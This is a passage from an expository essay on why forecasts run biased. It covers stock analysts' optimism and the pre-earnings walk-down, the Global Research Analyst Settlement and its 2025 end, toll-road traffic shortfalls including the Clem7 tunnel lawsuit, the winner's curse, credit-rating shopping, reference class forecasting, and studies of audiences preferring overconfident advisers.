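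These results show that optimists did better, but not that anyone deliberately skewed a forecast. Firms may have hired people who sincerely expected high profits. Hong and Kubik recount press reports that Merrill Lynch replaced the analyst Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. Cohen reportedly relied on valuation models and could not go along with company managers' projections for technology stocks, which Blodget was happy to follow. Optimists may also have had other skills that employers wanted. Hong and Kubik note that it takes some ability to write an optimistic report that clients find credible.

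### Recommendations for small investors, forecasts for large ones

Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for a way to tell sincerely optimistic analysts from strategic ones. Analysts publish both recommendations and earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be positive in both, while a strategic one should be more optimistic in whichever is more likely to influence naive investors.

Using American trading data from 1993 to 2002, they found that small investors followed analysts' recommendations literally but did not follow changes in earnings forecasts. Large investors responded strongly to the forecasts but discounted the recommendations, for example by selling when an analyst advised holding.

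They then compared *affiliated* analysts, whose firm had underwritten the company's shares, with unaffiliated ones. Affiliated analysts' recommendations were above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for unaffiliated analysts. For earnings forecasts the figures were 39% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average affiliated forecast was lower. Affiliated analysts were also quicker to upgrade a share than to downgrade it, while unaffiliated analysts showed no significant difference.

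The most telling result came from comparing each analyst's recommendation for a company with the same analyst's forecast for it. Higher recommendations went with higher forecasts among unaffiliated analysts, as one would expect from people who differ in how much they like a company, but with lower forecasts among affiliated analysts.

This resembles a forecaster whose private number is less optimistic than the public one, except that here both numbers are public and only the large investors pay attention to the less optimistic one. An analyst could honestly combine a "buy" with a low earnings forecast by thinking the share is underpriced, but it is hard to see why that view should be so much more common among analysts whose employers had underwritten the shares. The earnings forecast may not be the analyst's honest estimate either. Affiliated analysts' last forecasts before the results were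 more likely to be below the reported figure, which helped the company beat them. Some of these analysts may have deliberately made their recommendations too optimistic and their earnings forecasts too low.

### Why the bias reverses before the results

Suppose a company is going to report earnings of $1.00 a share. In February the average forecast is $1.10, by July it is $1.02, and just before the results it is 99 cents. The forecasts have become much more accurate, but the last one is a cent too low, so the company can announce that it beat expectations.

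Learning explains why the forecasts get closer to $1.00, but not why they fall below it. If analysts were honest and made good use of their information, their errors should average about zero at every stage of the year. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) summarises the evidence that they do not. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found that forecasts made more than 180 days ahead were too high on average, those made 91 to 180 days ahead were unbiased, and those made in the last 90 days were too low. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found the same "walk-down" in both annual and quarterly forecasts. As with the rain forecasts, an average over the whole record would hide much of this bias.

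Companies and analysts both seem to benefit. According to the same summary, companies that beat expectations had higher overall returns than those that missed them, even after counting the fall in share price as forecasts came down. Analysts who moved from optimism to pessimism were less likely to be fired.

Horton and colleagues studied analysts who cover banks and therefore forecast the profits of companies that might one day hire them. They chose analysts who covered both potential employers (banks with their own share-research departments) and financial companies without such departments, and compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of each year from 1999 to 2006. They used analysts at the top banks, who had less reason to move, as a benchmark.

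The analysts' first forecasts about potential employers were relatively optimistic, and their last ones were relatively pessimistic. Analysts whose last forecasts about these companies were pessimistic were also more likely to move to a higher-status firm. This was not true of pessimistic last forecasts about other companies.

The same people made both sets of forecasts, so neither general optimism nor a policy of hiring optimists can explain the difference. The two groups of companies were also similar in size, valuation and risk, but some other difference between them could still matter. For instance, a bank that employs its own analysts may be unusually good at managing what other analysts expect.

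Managers can steer analysts through *guidance*, meaning public or private hints about coming results. *Analysts’ Legal Records, Opportunism, and Career Consequences* provides some indirect evidence that private hints matter. It compared the roughly 11% of American analysts who had a legal record, mostly for minor offences such as speeding, with the rest. Those with records were more likely to walk their forecasts down and to combine optimistic recommendations with pessimistic forecasts. They were also more accurate than their colleagues, but only after Regulation FD barred companies from disclosing information selectively. The study's explanation is that they kept up private contact with managers when more scrupulous analysts stopped. That is plausible, but the study infers this contact from the accuracy of the forecasts.

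The link between the walk-down and speeding tickets suggests that the practice is not entirely honest, although a legal record is a crude measure of integrity. Analysts with a record were 25% less likely to get a job with an investment fund, but other research found that the walk-down helped careers. Banks may reward the practice while their clients, such as investment funds, penalize it.

Guidance also makes it harder to tell whether the analyst or the manager is shading. If an analyst believes a manager's gloomy hints and publishes a low forecast, the forecast is honest and the manager has misled investors. Companies can also adjust their reported earnings to meet or beat a forecast, so one that turns out too low may have been reasonable when the analyst made it. A low final forecast is therefore weaker evidence against the analyst than it first appears.

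### Sincere optimism and clients who check

Published forecasts can be too high on average even if every analyst is honest. Suppose five analysts estimate a company's earnings at 80 cents, 90 cents, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20, and the company then earns $1.00. If the two most pessimistic analysts don't cover the company, the average published forecast rises from $1.00 to $1.10. McNichols and O'Brien (1997) argued that analysts choose to cover companies they view favourably, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that this explains at least part of the optimism in recommendations. Analysts may drop companies they dislike because a negative report would upset managers, so commercial pressure can bias the average without changing any individual forecast.

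A similar explanation might apply to underwriting, if companies choose banks whose analysts already like them. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite evidence against this, that favourable recommendations did not increase a bank's chances of managing a company's later share or bond sales. But that finding also makes it less clear what banks gain. If optimism doesn't win underwriting business, some of the pressure on analysts may come from bankers who mistakenly believe it does.

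Large investors seem to restrain the bias. Ljungqvist and colleagues studied recommendations on 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000. Analysts were more optimistic when their bank already had a relationship with the company, and when it had a larger brokerage business. But the same analyst was more cautious in recommending shares owned mostly by institutions. Analysts also forecast those companies' earnings more accurately and reacted faster to bad news about them. Institutions can check research against results, vote in the annual poll and send their trades to another broker. Small investors have much less power to punish a bad forecast.

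A large bank also has a reputation to lose, which may restrain its analysts, so Cowen, Groysberg and Healy questioned whether regulators should concentrate on underwriters. They noted that brokers without an investment bank usually judge analysts only by the volume of trading in the stocks they cover, which could make these analysts at least as optimistic as those at underwriters. Ljungqvist and colleagues' results partly support the idea that reputation restrains analysts. Analysts at banks with a large share of the underwriting market and loyal clients made less aggressive recommendations than others.

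Charalambous and colleagues object that Cowen, Groysberg and Healy did not separately test forecasts about a bank's own clients. A bank's analysts could be less optimistic than a broker's on average and still favour the companies that pay the bank, and a comparison between the two kinds of firm would not show this.

### The 2003 settlement

After the dot-com crash, American regulators took action against banks that had published biased research to please their investment-banking clients. In 2003, under the Global Research Analyst Settlement, ten of the largest banks paid nearly $1.4 billion. Two more firms settled in 2004. The banks had to stop funding research with underwriting income and chaperone every communication between analysts and investment bankers. New industry-wide rules also banned paying analysts for bringing in investment-banking business.

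Charalambous and colleagues review mixed research on what happened next. One study found less bias in both recommendations and earnings forecasts. Another found that the shares analysts recommended most highly still tended to do worse afterwards. A third found that analysts were still reluctant to publish pessimistic recommendations about their banks' clients. In Charalambous and colleagues' own data, affiliated analysts still set more optimistic target prices than unaffiliated ones after 2004.

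Charalambous and colleagues also found that optimism varied between firms under the same rules. Among affiliated analysts, a rise of 7.7 percentage points in the proportion of women among a firm's analysts was associated with a drop in optimism of 4% to 12% of its average level. The overall pattern also held for male analysts, and Charalambous and colleagues take it as evidence that a firm's culture affects its forecasts.

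It is difficult to say which part of the reforms worked, because so much changed at once. Investment banks cut their spending on share research by more than 40% from its level in 2000, which would have affected forecasts even without new rules. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) cites a study which found that analysts at the punished banks became less optimistic, but that the rules applied to everyone had little effect. The fines and bad publicity may have mattered more than the restrictions.

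### What happened when analysts rejoined the sales process

A later law, the JOBS Act of April 2012, provides a cleaner test because it relaxed one restriction on analysts and left the others in place, including the rules on how banks could pay them. The Act made it easier for companies with annual revenue below $1 billion to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Analysts at the banks underwriting these IPOs could now attend meetings where bankers pitched for the business, and talk to potential investors before the sale.

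Dambra and colleagues compared the underwriters' analysts with independent analysts covering the same companies, who would also have become more optimistic if the whole market had. They then made the same comparison for larger companies, to which the Act did not apply. A general change among underwriters' analysts would have appeared there too.

After the Act, the underwriters' analysts became less accurate relative to independent ones. This decline was greater at the smaller companies by 0.42% of the share price, which on a $20 share is an extra error of about 8 cents in forecast earnings per share. The optimism of the underwriters' analysts increased by a similar amount.

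Investors reacted less to the new reports, so they seem to have recognised some of the bias, but they did not allow for all of it. People who bought shares after the underwriters' analysts began coverage lost 3% to 4% by the company's next earnings announcement.

The losers were probably mostly small investors. Earlier research found that institutions often sell their IPO shares when this coverage begins, and that small investors are less likely to correct for analysts' bias. Dambra and colleagues infer that money passed from small investors to institutions, though they did not trace who bought and who sold.

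Banks and analysts also appear to have gained. After the Act, optimistic coverage was more closely associated with heavy trading, which brings in commissions, and with a higher offer price, which increases the underwriting fee. Companies benefited from the higher price but also gave up money, because optimism was also associated with a larger gap between the offer price and the market price that followed. Optimism may not have caused these gains, since a popular IPO could itself make analysts more optimistic.

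Meetings with managers and bankers should have given analysts more information and so improved their forecasts. The forecasts became less accurate instead, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the bias. The analysts may have believed their forecasts, because someone who helps to sell a company may come to believe the sales pitch. Whether or not they did, the bias increased without any change in the rules on pay, so banning payment for biased research is not enough to prevent it. This finding comes from small, young companies at the time of their IPOs and may not apply to established ones.

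### The end of the settlement

The settlement's restrictions lasted until December 2025. The remaining banks had asked to end them in motions filed that June and December. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), they argued that the restrictions, including the barrier to communication between analysts and bankers, were no longer necessary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, agreed on 5 December. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists a newer rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, as part of the banks' case. NYU Law's database entry *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* records that the court granted the bank's request on 16 December.

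Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*, especially the loss of chaperones. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in *Time to Move On* (January 2026). He pointed out that FINRA's Rule 2241 still stops investment bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and that it covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement. He also pointed out that analysts at several banks in the settlement had improperly solicited business from a company planning an IPO in 2014, so the chaperones had not prevented misconduct. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, but his example is fair.

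The JOBS Act evidence gives Levitt's concern some support, because it suggests that contact with bankers can bias analysts even when the rules on pay stay the same. But the two changes are not equivalent, since Rule 2241 still requires barriers between analysts and bankers. Researchers could test the effect of the December 2025 change by comparing how forecasts shifted afterwards at the settlement's banks and at firms that only ever had to follow Rule 2241.

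That comparison will be harder to make if the rule changes. FINRA's agenda of 12 October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" its research rules as far as the law allows. FINRA had held a roundtable on the subject in January and was still gathering views.

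## What happens when the buyer of a forecast wants a project approved?

Toll roads tend to carry less traffic than forecast. In one comparison of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels, first-year traffic averaged 77% of the forecast. Many of the people who pay for these forecasts need a high one to borrow money or win a contract. But the shortfall alone doesn't prove that forecasters inflated their numbers. If governments and investors tended to choose the projects or bids with the highest forecasts, the chosen forecasts would be too high on average even if they were honest.

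A toll-road forecast estimates how many vehicles a day will pay to use the road. A consultancy usually prepares it for a government, or for a company bidding for the right to build the road and collect the tolls. The client then uses it to persuade someone else, such as a minister, a bank or the investing public, to back the project. Nobody can check the forecast against actual traffic until the road is open, and by then the consultancy has been paid.

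### How far traffic fell short

Robert Bain and colleagues made the comparison of 104 toll roads between 2002 and 2005 for Standard & Poor's, a credit-rating agency. A 2011 review by BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, summarises the results. Individual roads varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, but average traffic was about nine standard errors below 100% of the forecast, so bad luck on a few roads doesn't explain the shortfall. Neither does a slow start, because traffic was still only 77% to 80% of the forecast over the first five years.

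In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues Skamris Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual first-year traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. They found a different pattern in this sample, which included railways and mostly toll-free roads.

| Projects | Average first-year traffic compared with forecast |
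|---|---|
| 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels (Bain) | 23% lower |
| 5 Australian toll roads (Li and Hensher, cited by BITRE) | 45% lower |
| 183 roads, about 90% of them toll-free (Flyvbjerg) | 9.5% higher |
| 25 railways (Flyvbjerg) | 51% lower |

The railway figure leaves out two German lines that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. With them, the shortfall is 40%. Railways also cost an average of 45% more than forecast, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). If benefits are proportional to passengers, a railway with half the forecast passengers and a 45% overrun returns about a third of the forecast benefit per dollar. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) describes a later Flyvbjerg sample of 2,062 projects in 104 countries.

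Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference between rail and road forecasts to competition for public funds. Rail promoters usually have to compete harder, so they have more reason to exaggerate passenger numbers and understate costs. A promoter who publishes a realistic forecast may lose the funds to one who exaggerates. Flyvbjerg has also argued that honest errors should average about zero and shrink as methods improve, whereas the rail forecasts stayed too high for 30 years.

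They also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for railways but not a main one for roads. Some explanations came from project managers and others from researchers. The data don't fully separate the two, so it is unclear how many managers said that forecasts had been deliberately slanted.

There is some direct evidence that forecasters had a stake in the outcome. *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014), an article on the advocacy site Streetsblog SF, reports that the consultancy Wilbur Smith stood to receive $12 million in contracts if investors bought the bonds for a toll road whose traffic it had forecast. The road attracted between a third and a half of the forecast traffic and went bankrupt in 2010. The contracts would have given the consultancy a motive to overstate traffic, but it may have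 believed its forecast.

### Honest errors that run upwards

Forecasting traffic on a toll road is harder than on a free one, because the forecaster has to guess how many drivers will pay. BITRE's review describes a common shortcut of giving all drivers on the same kind of trip the same average value of time. Suppose nine out of ten drivers would pay $15 to save an hour and the other would pay $65, an average of $20. A new road saves them each 15 minutes for a $4 toll, or $16 an hour. A model that uses the average predicts that all ten will take the road, but only one will. Surveys add to the overestimate, because people tend to say they would pay more than they do.

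In Bain's work, toll-free roads carried 96% of their forecast traffic and toll roads carried 76%. We would expect this gap if forecasters inflate their forecasts when investors need revenue, but we would also expect it from these honest mistakes.

Bain has listed 21 ways to inflate a toll-road forecast. For example, a forecaster can use the top of the range for population growth, drop low traffic counts as outliers, count on housing that nobody has committed to build, and assume that drivers will switch to the new road quickly. If each of these four choices adds 5%, the forecast will be almost 22% too high, though a reviewer might accept any one of them. A sincere optimist could make all four, and Bain (2016), in *Travel Demand Forecasts*, left the motive open, labelling the bias "Optimism Bias (or 'Strategic Misrepresentation'??)".

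Other researchers doubt that bias is the main problem. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, review a long dispute in which Peter Love and others attribute cost overruns mostly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting. They also criticise a study that found no optimism bias in its cost estimates and assumed that strategic misrepresentation was the cause.

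Part of the dispute is over which forecast to compare with the final cost. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from when they first appeared in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. Measuring from the first estimate therefore gives a much larger overrun than measuring from the estimate at the go-ahead. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the forecast available when the government decided to build. That is the right one in principle, but governments often commit themselves well before the formal decision.

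### Choosing the highest of five honest forecasts

Suppose five companies bid for the right to run a toll road that will really carry 50,000 vehicles a day. Each hires an honest forecaster. The forecasts are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, or 10,000 vehicles. The company with the highest forecast expects the most revenue, so it makes the best offer and wins.

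The winning forecast will almost always be too high. It is too low only if all five are too low, which happens one time in 32. To find the average excess, take each possible error x (in standard deviations), and weight it by the chance that one forecaster makes that error and the other four make lower ones:

expected highest error = 5 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

Here φ(x) is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is below x. Multiplying 1.16 by 20% gives an average excess of about 23%, so the winner expects about 61,600 vehicles a day. The excess grows with the number of bidders.

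| Honest forecasts to choose from | Average excess of the highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 31% |

With five bidders, actual traffic would average about 82% of the winning forecast, not far from Bain's 77%. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The example probably overstates the effect, because real forecasters share data and models, and choosing among forecasts doesn't increase an error they all share. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five, the winning forecast's excess over actual traffic falls to about 16%. Bidders who understand the curse can also lower their forecasts to allow for it, though BITRE points out that they have less reason to be careful if they expect the government to rescue a failing road.

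The losing forecasts can help distinguish the winner's curse from shading. If all five forecasters are honest, the average of their forecasts is unbiased even though the highest is not. If they are all shading, the losing forecasts will tend to be too high as well. A government that kept every bidder's forecast could check this over a few dozen roads.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that when a government uses unbiased but uncertain forecasts to choose among projects, the chosen projects will disappoint on average. They then simulated the effect with 461 road and rail investments that Sweden had considered. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to produce forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefits relative to cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the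 forecasts overstated the chosen projects' benefits by about 15% and understated their costs by about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both biases were around 30%.

Because of selection, honest errors need not average zero among the projects that get built. Selection also weakens the comparison between rail and road. If rail projects compete harder for funds, governments reject more of them, and Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that stricter selection makes the bias larger. Selection probably doesn't explain everything, though. The rail forecasts averaged 106% above actual traffic, far more than in these simulations, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

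Selection can also change who makes the forecasts over time. A consultancy whose honest methods produce low numbers will lose clients to one whose honest methods produce high numbers. Similarly, a bank can hire sincerely optimistic analysts, and a buyer can try several AI predictors and keep the one whose forecasts suit it best.

### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or government selling the bonds, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating and wants a high one because investors then accept a lower interest rate. An agency may raise its rating to keep the issuer's business. But even if every agency is honest, the issuer can ask several for provisional ratings and pay only for the highest. If three honest agencies' ratings vary independently around the right answer with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest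 will be 0.85 of a grade too high on average.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found strong evidence that who pays affects the rating. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. During that period, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Both agencies rated these bonds, so issuers choosing the more generous agency can't explain the change. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, however, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before.

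Covitz and Harrison (2003) tested whether rating agencies delay downgrades to please the issuers who pay them. If they do, bond prices should fall well before the downgrade, especially for the most valuable clients. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this in about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's, and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations. The two studies are compatible because Covitz and Harrison examined changes to existing ratings, whereas an issuer has the most bargaining power before the first rating, when it can still choose another agency.

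### The Clem7 tunnel

In mid-2006 RiverCity Motorway asked the public to invest in a toll tunnel under the Brisbane River in Australia. Its offer document included a letter in which the engineering firm AECOM summarised its traffic forecasts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), AECOM's full report to the company contained a "base" case, intended for shareholders, and a more conservative "bank" case, intended for lenders, but the letter gave only the base case.

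The lower forecast doesn't show that AECOM disbelieved the higher one. Lenders don't share in the profits if traffic is heavy, so they have reason to ask what happens if it is light, and BITRE recommends preparing both kinds of scenario. But the letter the public saw didn't include the more cautious numbers.

The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reported that AECOM had forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after the tunnel opened. The tunnel averaged 24,000 a day in the first six months after tolls began in April 2010, and traffic was still around that level two years later. RiverCity went into receivership in February 2011, less than a year after the tunnel opened. In 2013 a new owner bought the tunnel for A$618 million, about a fifth of the A$3 billion it had cost to build, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

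Investors sued AECOM in May 2012. The group grew to 696 members, led by Stephen and Kim Hopkins, who had bought 40,000 units for their retirement fund. They alleged that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts and had failed to disclose important information. A court could have accepted both claims without deciding that AECOM had published numbers it didn't believe. AECOM sought contributions from RiverCity and eight other parties, including a bank, a law firm and an economic research institute.

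AECOM settled a separate claim by RiverCity's receivers in 2015. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* puts that payment at A$201 million, while Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015) gives $197 million. The investors' claim was due for a three-month trial from September 2016, but by the end of May the parties had agreed to settle it for A$121 million, including more than A$19 million for the investors' legal costs. *River City Motorway*, a page by Omni Bridgeway, which funded the claim, records that nobody admitted liability. The judge ruled only that the settlement was fair, so no court decided whether the forecast had been reasonable or whether AECOM had believed it.

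The winner's curse is a poor explanation for an error this large. If honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 20%, the highest of five will almost never be four times the true figure. Either forecasts for new city tunnels are much less reliable than that, or something pushed this one up. It could have been commercial pressure, an honest mistake about how many drivers would pay, or both.

The settlements made this forecast very expensive, and they may have made other forecasters more careful. But lawsuits can also drive forecasters out of the market. AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. Arup, another engineering firm, settled a similar Australian claim, but ENR reported that it was believed to still offer such traffic forecasts.

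### Adjusting forecasts by the record of past projects

Flyvbjerg's main remedy is *reference class forecasting*, based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster collects similar past projects, measures how far off their forecasts were, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. For example, Flyvbjerg's figures suggest that a railway's cost estimate needs to rise by 40% to have an even chance of being enough, and by 68% to have a 90% chance.

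Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 projects approved after that overran their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier government review of 50 large public projects. Of 68 American projects that did not use the method, 53% finished within a budget that was supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time. In Britain, 62% finished within a budget that was supposed to be sufficient 50% of the time.

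This is good evidence that the budgets became more realistic, but it doesn't show that projects became cheaper. A project that costs £138 million overruns a £100 million budget by 38%, but it overruns by only 5% if the government raises the budget to £131 million in advance. The earlier review also covered different projects, and Park measured overruns only from the final approval, when much of the increase in costs has usually already happened.

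Individual budgets were still often wrong, and the British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. In the terms used for rain forecasts, the adjustment can fix calibration but adds no resolution. If a government raises every project's estimated costs by the same percentage, the ranking doesn't change, so it will choose the same projects if it approves the same number. Eliasson and Fosgerau also showed that demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs increases the remaining bias, although the chosen projects are better on average.

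Promoters may also learn to cheat by submitting a lower estimate if they know that officials will add 40% to it. Flyvbjerg therefore expected the method to help little where the main problem was political pressure rather than honest optimism. Kahneman told Park that the method should work against both, provided that independent agencies did the checking. The British results support Kahneman's view, but only for costs, since the Department for Transport does not apply the method to benefits such as traffic.

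Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the evidence generally positive but mixed. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have prevented some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement in the project's cost estimates.

The simplest correction for toll roads would be to multiply each forecast by Bain's 77%. That would make the forecasts right on average, as long as forecasters didn't respond by raising their numbers. It would not have saved the Clem7 investors, because the adjusted forecast would still have been 77,000 vehicles a day, more than three times the actual traffic.

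Outside review may be harder to manipulate, because a reviewer who earns nothing from the project has no reason to skew the forecast. Eliasson cites research finding that Norway greatly reduced its cost overruns after introducing external checks on initial estimates, although this evidence, too, is about costs. Eliasson proposes delaying the final decision until better estimates are available. Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the national plan, even if its costs rise sharply, so promoters gain a lot from an optimistic early forecast. They would gain less if the government were willing to cancel such projects.

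## Do audiences prefer confident and welcome forecasts to calibrated ones?

People often prefer an adviser who sounds certain to one who is well calibrated, especially when they can't easily check who was right. But they don't seem to mind advice that is stated as probabilities, and they quickly stop trusting an adviser who is confidently and visibly wrong. People also tend to like hopeful advisers, though the best-known study, on cancer patients, can't show that any doctor deliberately gave too hopeful a prognosis.

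An audience that prefers confident forecasts would reward a forecaster for moving probabilities away from 50%, so that 65% becomes 80% and 35% becomes 20%. An audience that prefers good news would reward a forecaster for raising the probability of good outcomes, so that a 35% chance of recovery becomes 50% and a 65% chance becomes 80%. Errors caused by overconfidence can cancel out in an average, as with some of the rain forecasts.

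### Two-thirds would hire the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other predicted the same direction for every stock but with 15 points more confidence, so a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds said they would rather hire that adviser.

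The extra confidence made the forecasts much worse. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, a forecast of 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. A forecast of 80% adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the stock could get the same score by saying 50%.

The students didn't notice the overconfidence even though they saw how the stocks turned out. Both advisers were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks, and on each of those 18 the overconfident adviser's forecast was closer to the outcome. A student who counted how often each adviser came closer would have favored the overconfident one 18 to 6. That adviser's large errors on the other six stocks made the total squared error worse, but a student would have had to add up the squared errors to see this. Even a careful student would have struggled to prove overconfidence from so few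 forecasts. If an adviser says 80% 24 times and is right 65% of the time, the shortfall is still less than two standard deviations.

The students also had little reason to choose carefully, because they do not seem to have earned anything for choosing well. But paying people for good choices doesn't always improve them. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe an experiment in which researchers made some people feel confident about a maths quiz and others feel unconfident, regardless of ability. Observers then bet on which group would do better. They knew the researchers had assigned confidence at random, but they still bet on the confident group and lost money, because confidence had no effect on the scores.

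### What competition does to advisers

If confidence attracts customers, advisers who compete for them should become more confident. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) tested this by having people sell advice. Advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. When several advisers competed for the same customers, they became more overconfident. This happened even when some advisers were better than others, so it was not only because customers had no other way to choose between them.

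A 2009 New Scientist article, which a finance blog reprinted as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, gives more detail of what was probably the same research. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave more and more precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave one person's advice. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence influenced them more.

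Moore and Bazerman call this a "confidence arms race". Confidence is a useful signal as long as advisers who know more express more of it. If they all claim to be 95% sure, the customer can no longer use their confidence to tell who knows more. In the terms used for rain forecasts, the arms race can destroy resolution as well as calibration.

### People accept a percentage

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found in 11 studies with 4,806 participants that people do not dislike advice just because it is uncertain. This suggests that a forecaster who gives a baseball team a 57% chance will not necessarily lose customers to one who simply says the team will win.

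In the first six of Gaertig and Simmons's studies, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's professional basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each prediction, they received advice based on well-calibrated betting markets. The researchers varied how confident the adviser sounded separately from how certain the advice was. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure but". They did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, and they rated a 57% chance of a Chicago Cubs win above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win. However, they liked advice that used the word "probably" less than a flat prediction.

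In two later studies, people chose between advisers. When one adviser gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate probability, more than four-fifths of participants chose the one who gave the probability, whichever adviser that was. One of the advisers was chosen 82.4% of the time when giving the probability and 16.2% of the time when giving the flat prediction.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) got similar results with confidence intervals, which give a range around an estimate. In all but one of the studies that tested this, people were more likely to choose an adviser's estimate over their own when the adviser's estimate included an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant.

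A forecaster may lose nothing by publishing percentages instead of flat predictions and still gain by publishing 80% instead of 65%. Gaertig and Simmons showed in 2018 that people accept an honest probability when the alternative is a flat prediction. But when Price and Stone's students chose between an honest probability and an inflated one, they preferred the inflated one. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people's preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. Their conclusion that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident therefore seems too strong.

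The subject of the forecast may also matter. Rude (2023) asks whether the conflicting findings on confidence depend on the kind of uncertainty people think they face. Someone who is only 30% sure of a person's weight seems not to know it, whereas someone who gives a team a 57% chance may know everything there is to know before the game. This could explain why confidence helped sell advice about weights, while forecasts given as percentages did well for baseball. It doesn't explain Price and Stone's results, because stock prices are also hard to predict.

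*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) finds that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow certainty. Advisers could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. This is encouraging because a good forecaster's confidence should vary with the evidence, though an adviser could vary it at random and look just as thoughtful.

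### When the adviser's record is visible

Confidence can backfire once people see that it was misplaced. In experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, participants read about eyewitnesses who turned out to have made a mistake. Witnesses who had been confident lost much more credibility than those who had not. Tenney suggests that people assume an adviser is well calibrated until they learn otherwise.

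Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied when people rely on an adviser's confidence and when they check it. Participants, mostly students, guessed weights from photographs and earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, with the number of tickets set by a version of the Brier score. Each had a fictional adviser who was about 95% or 30% confident. Half the advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, and half were wrong about all of them.

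In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. After five more photographs without this feedback, they rated their advisers' credibility from 1 to 5. Among the advisers who had been wrong, the confident ones averaged 2.23 and the unconfident ones 2.84. Among those who had been right, the confident ones averaged slightly higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67.

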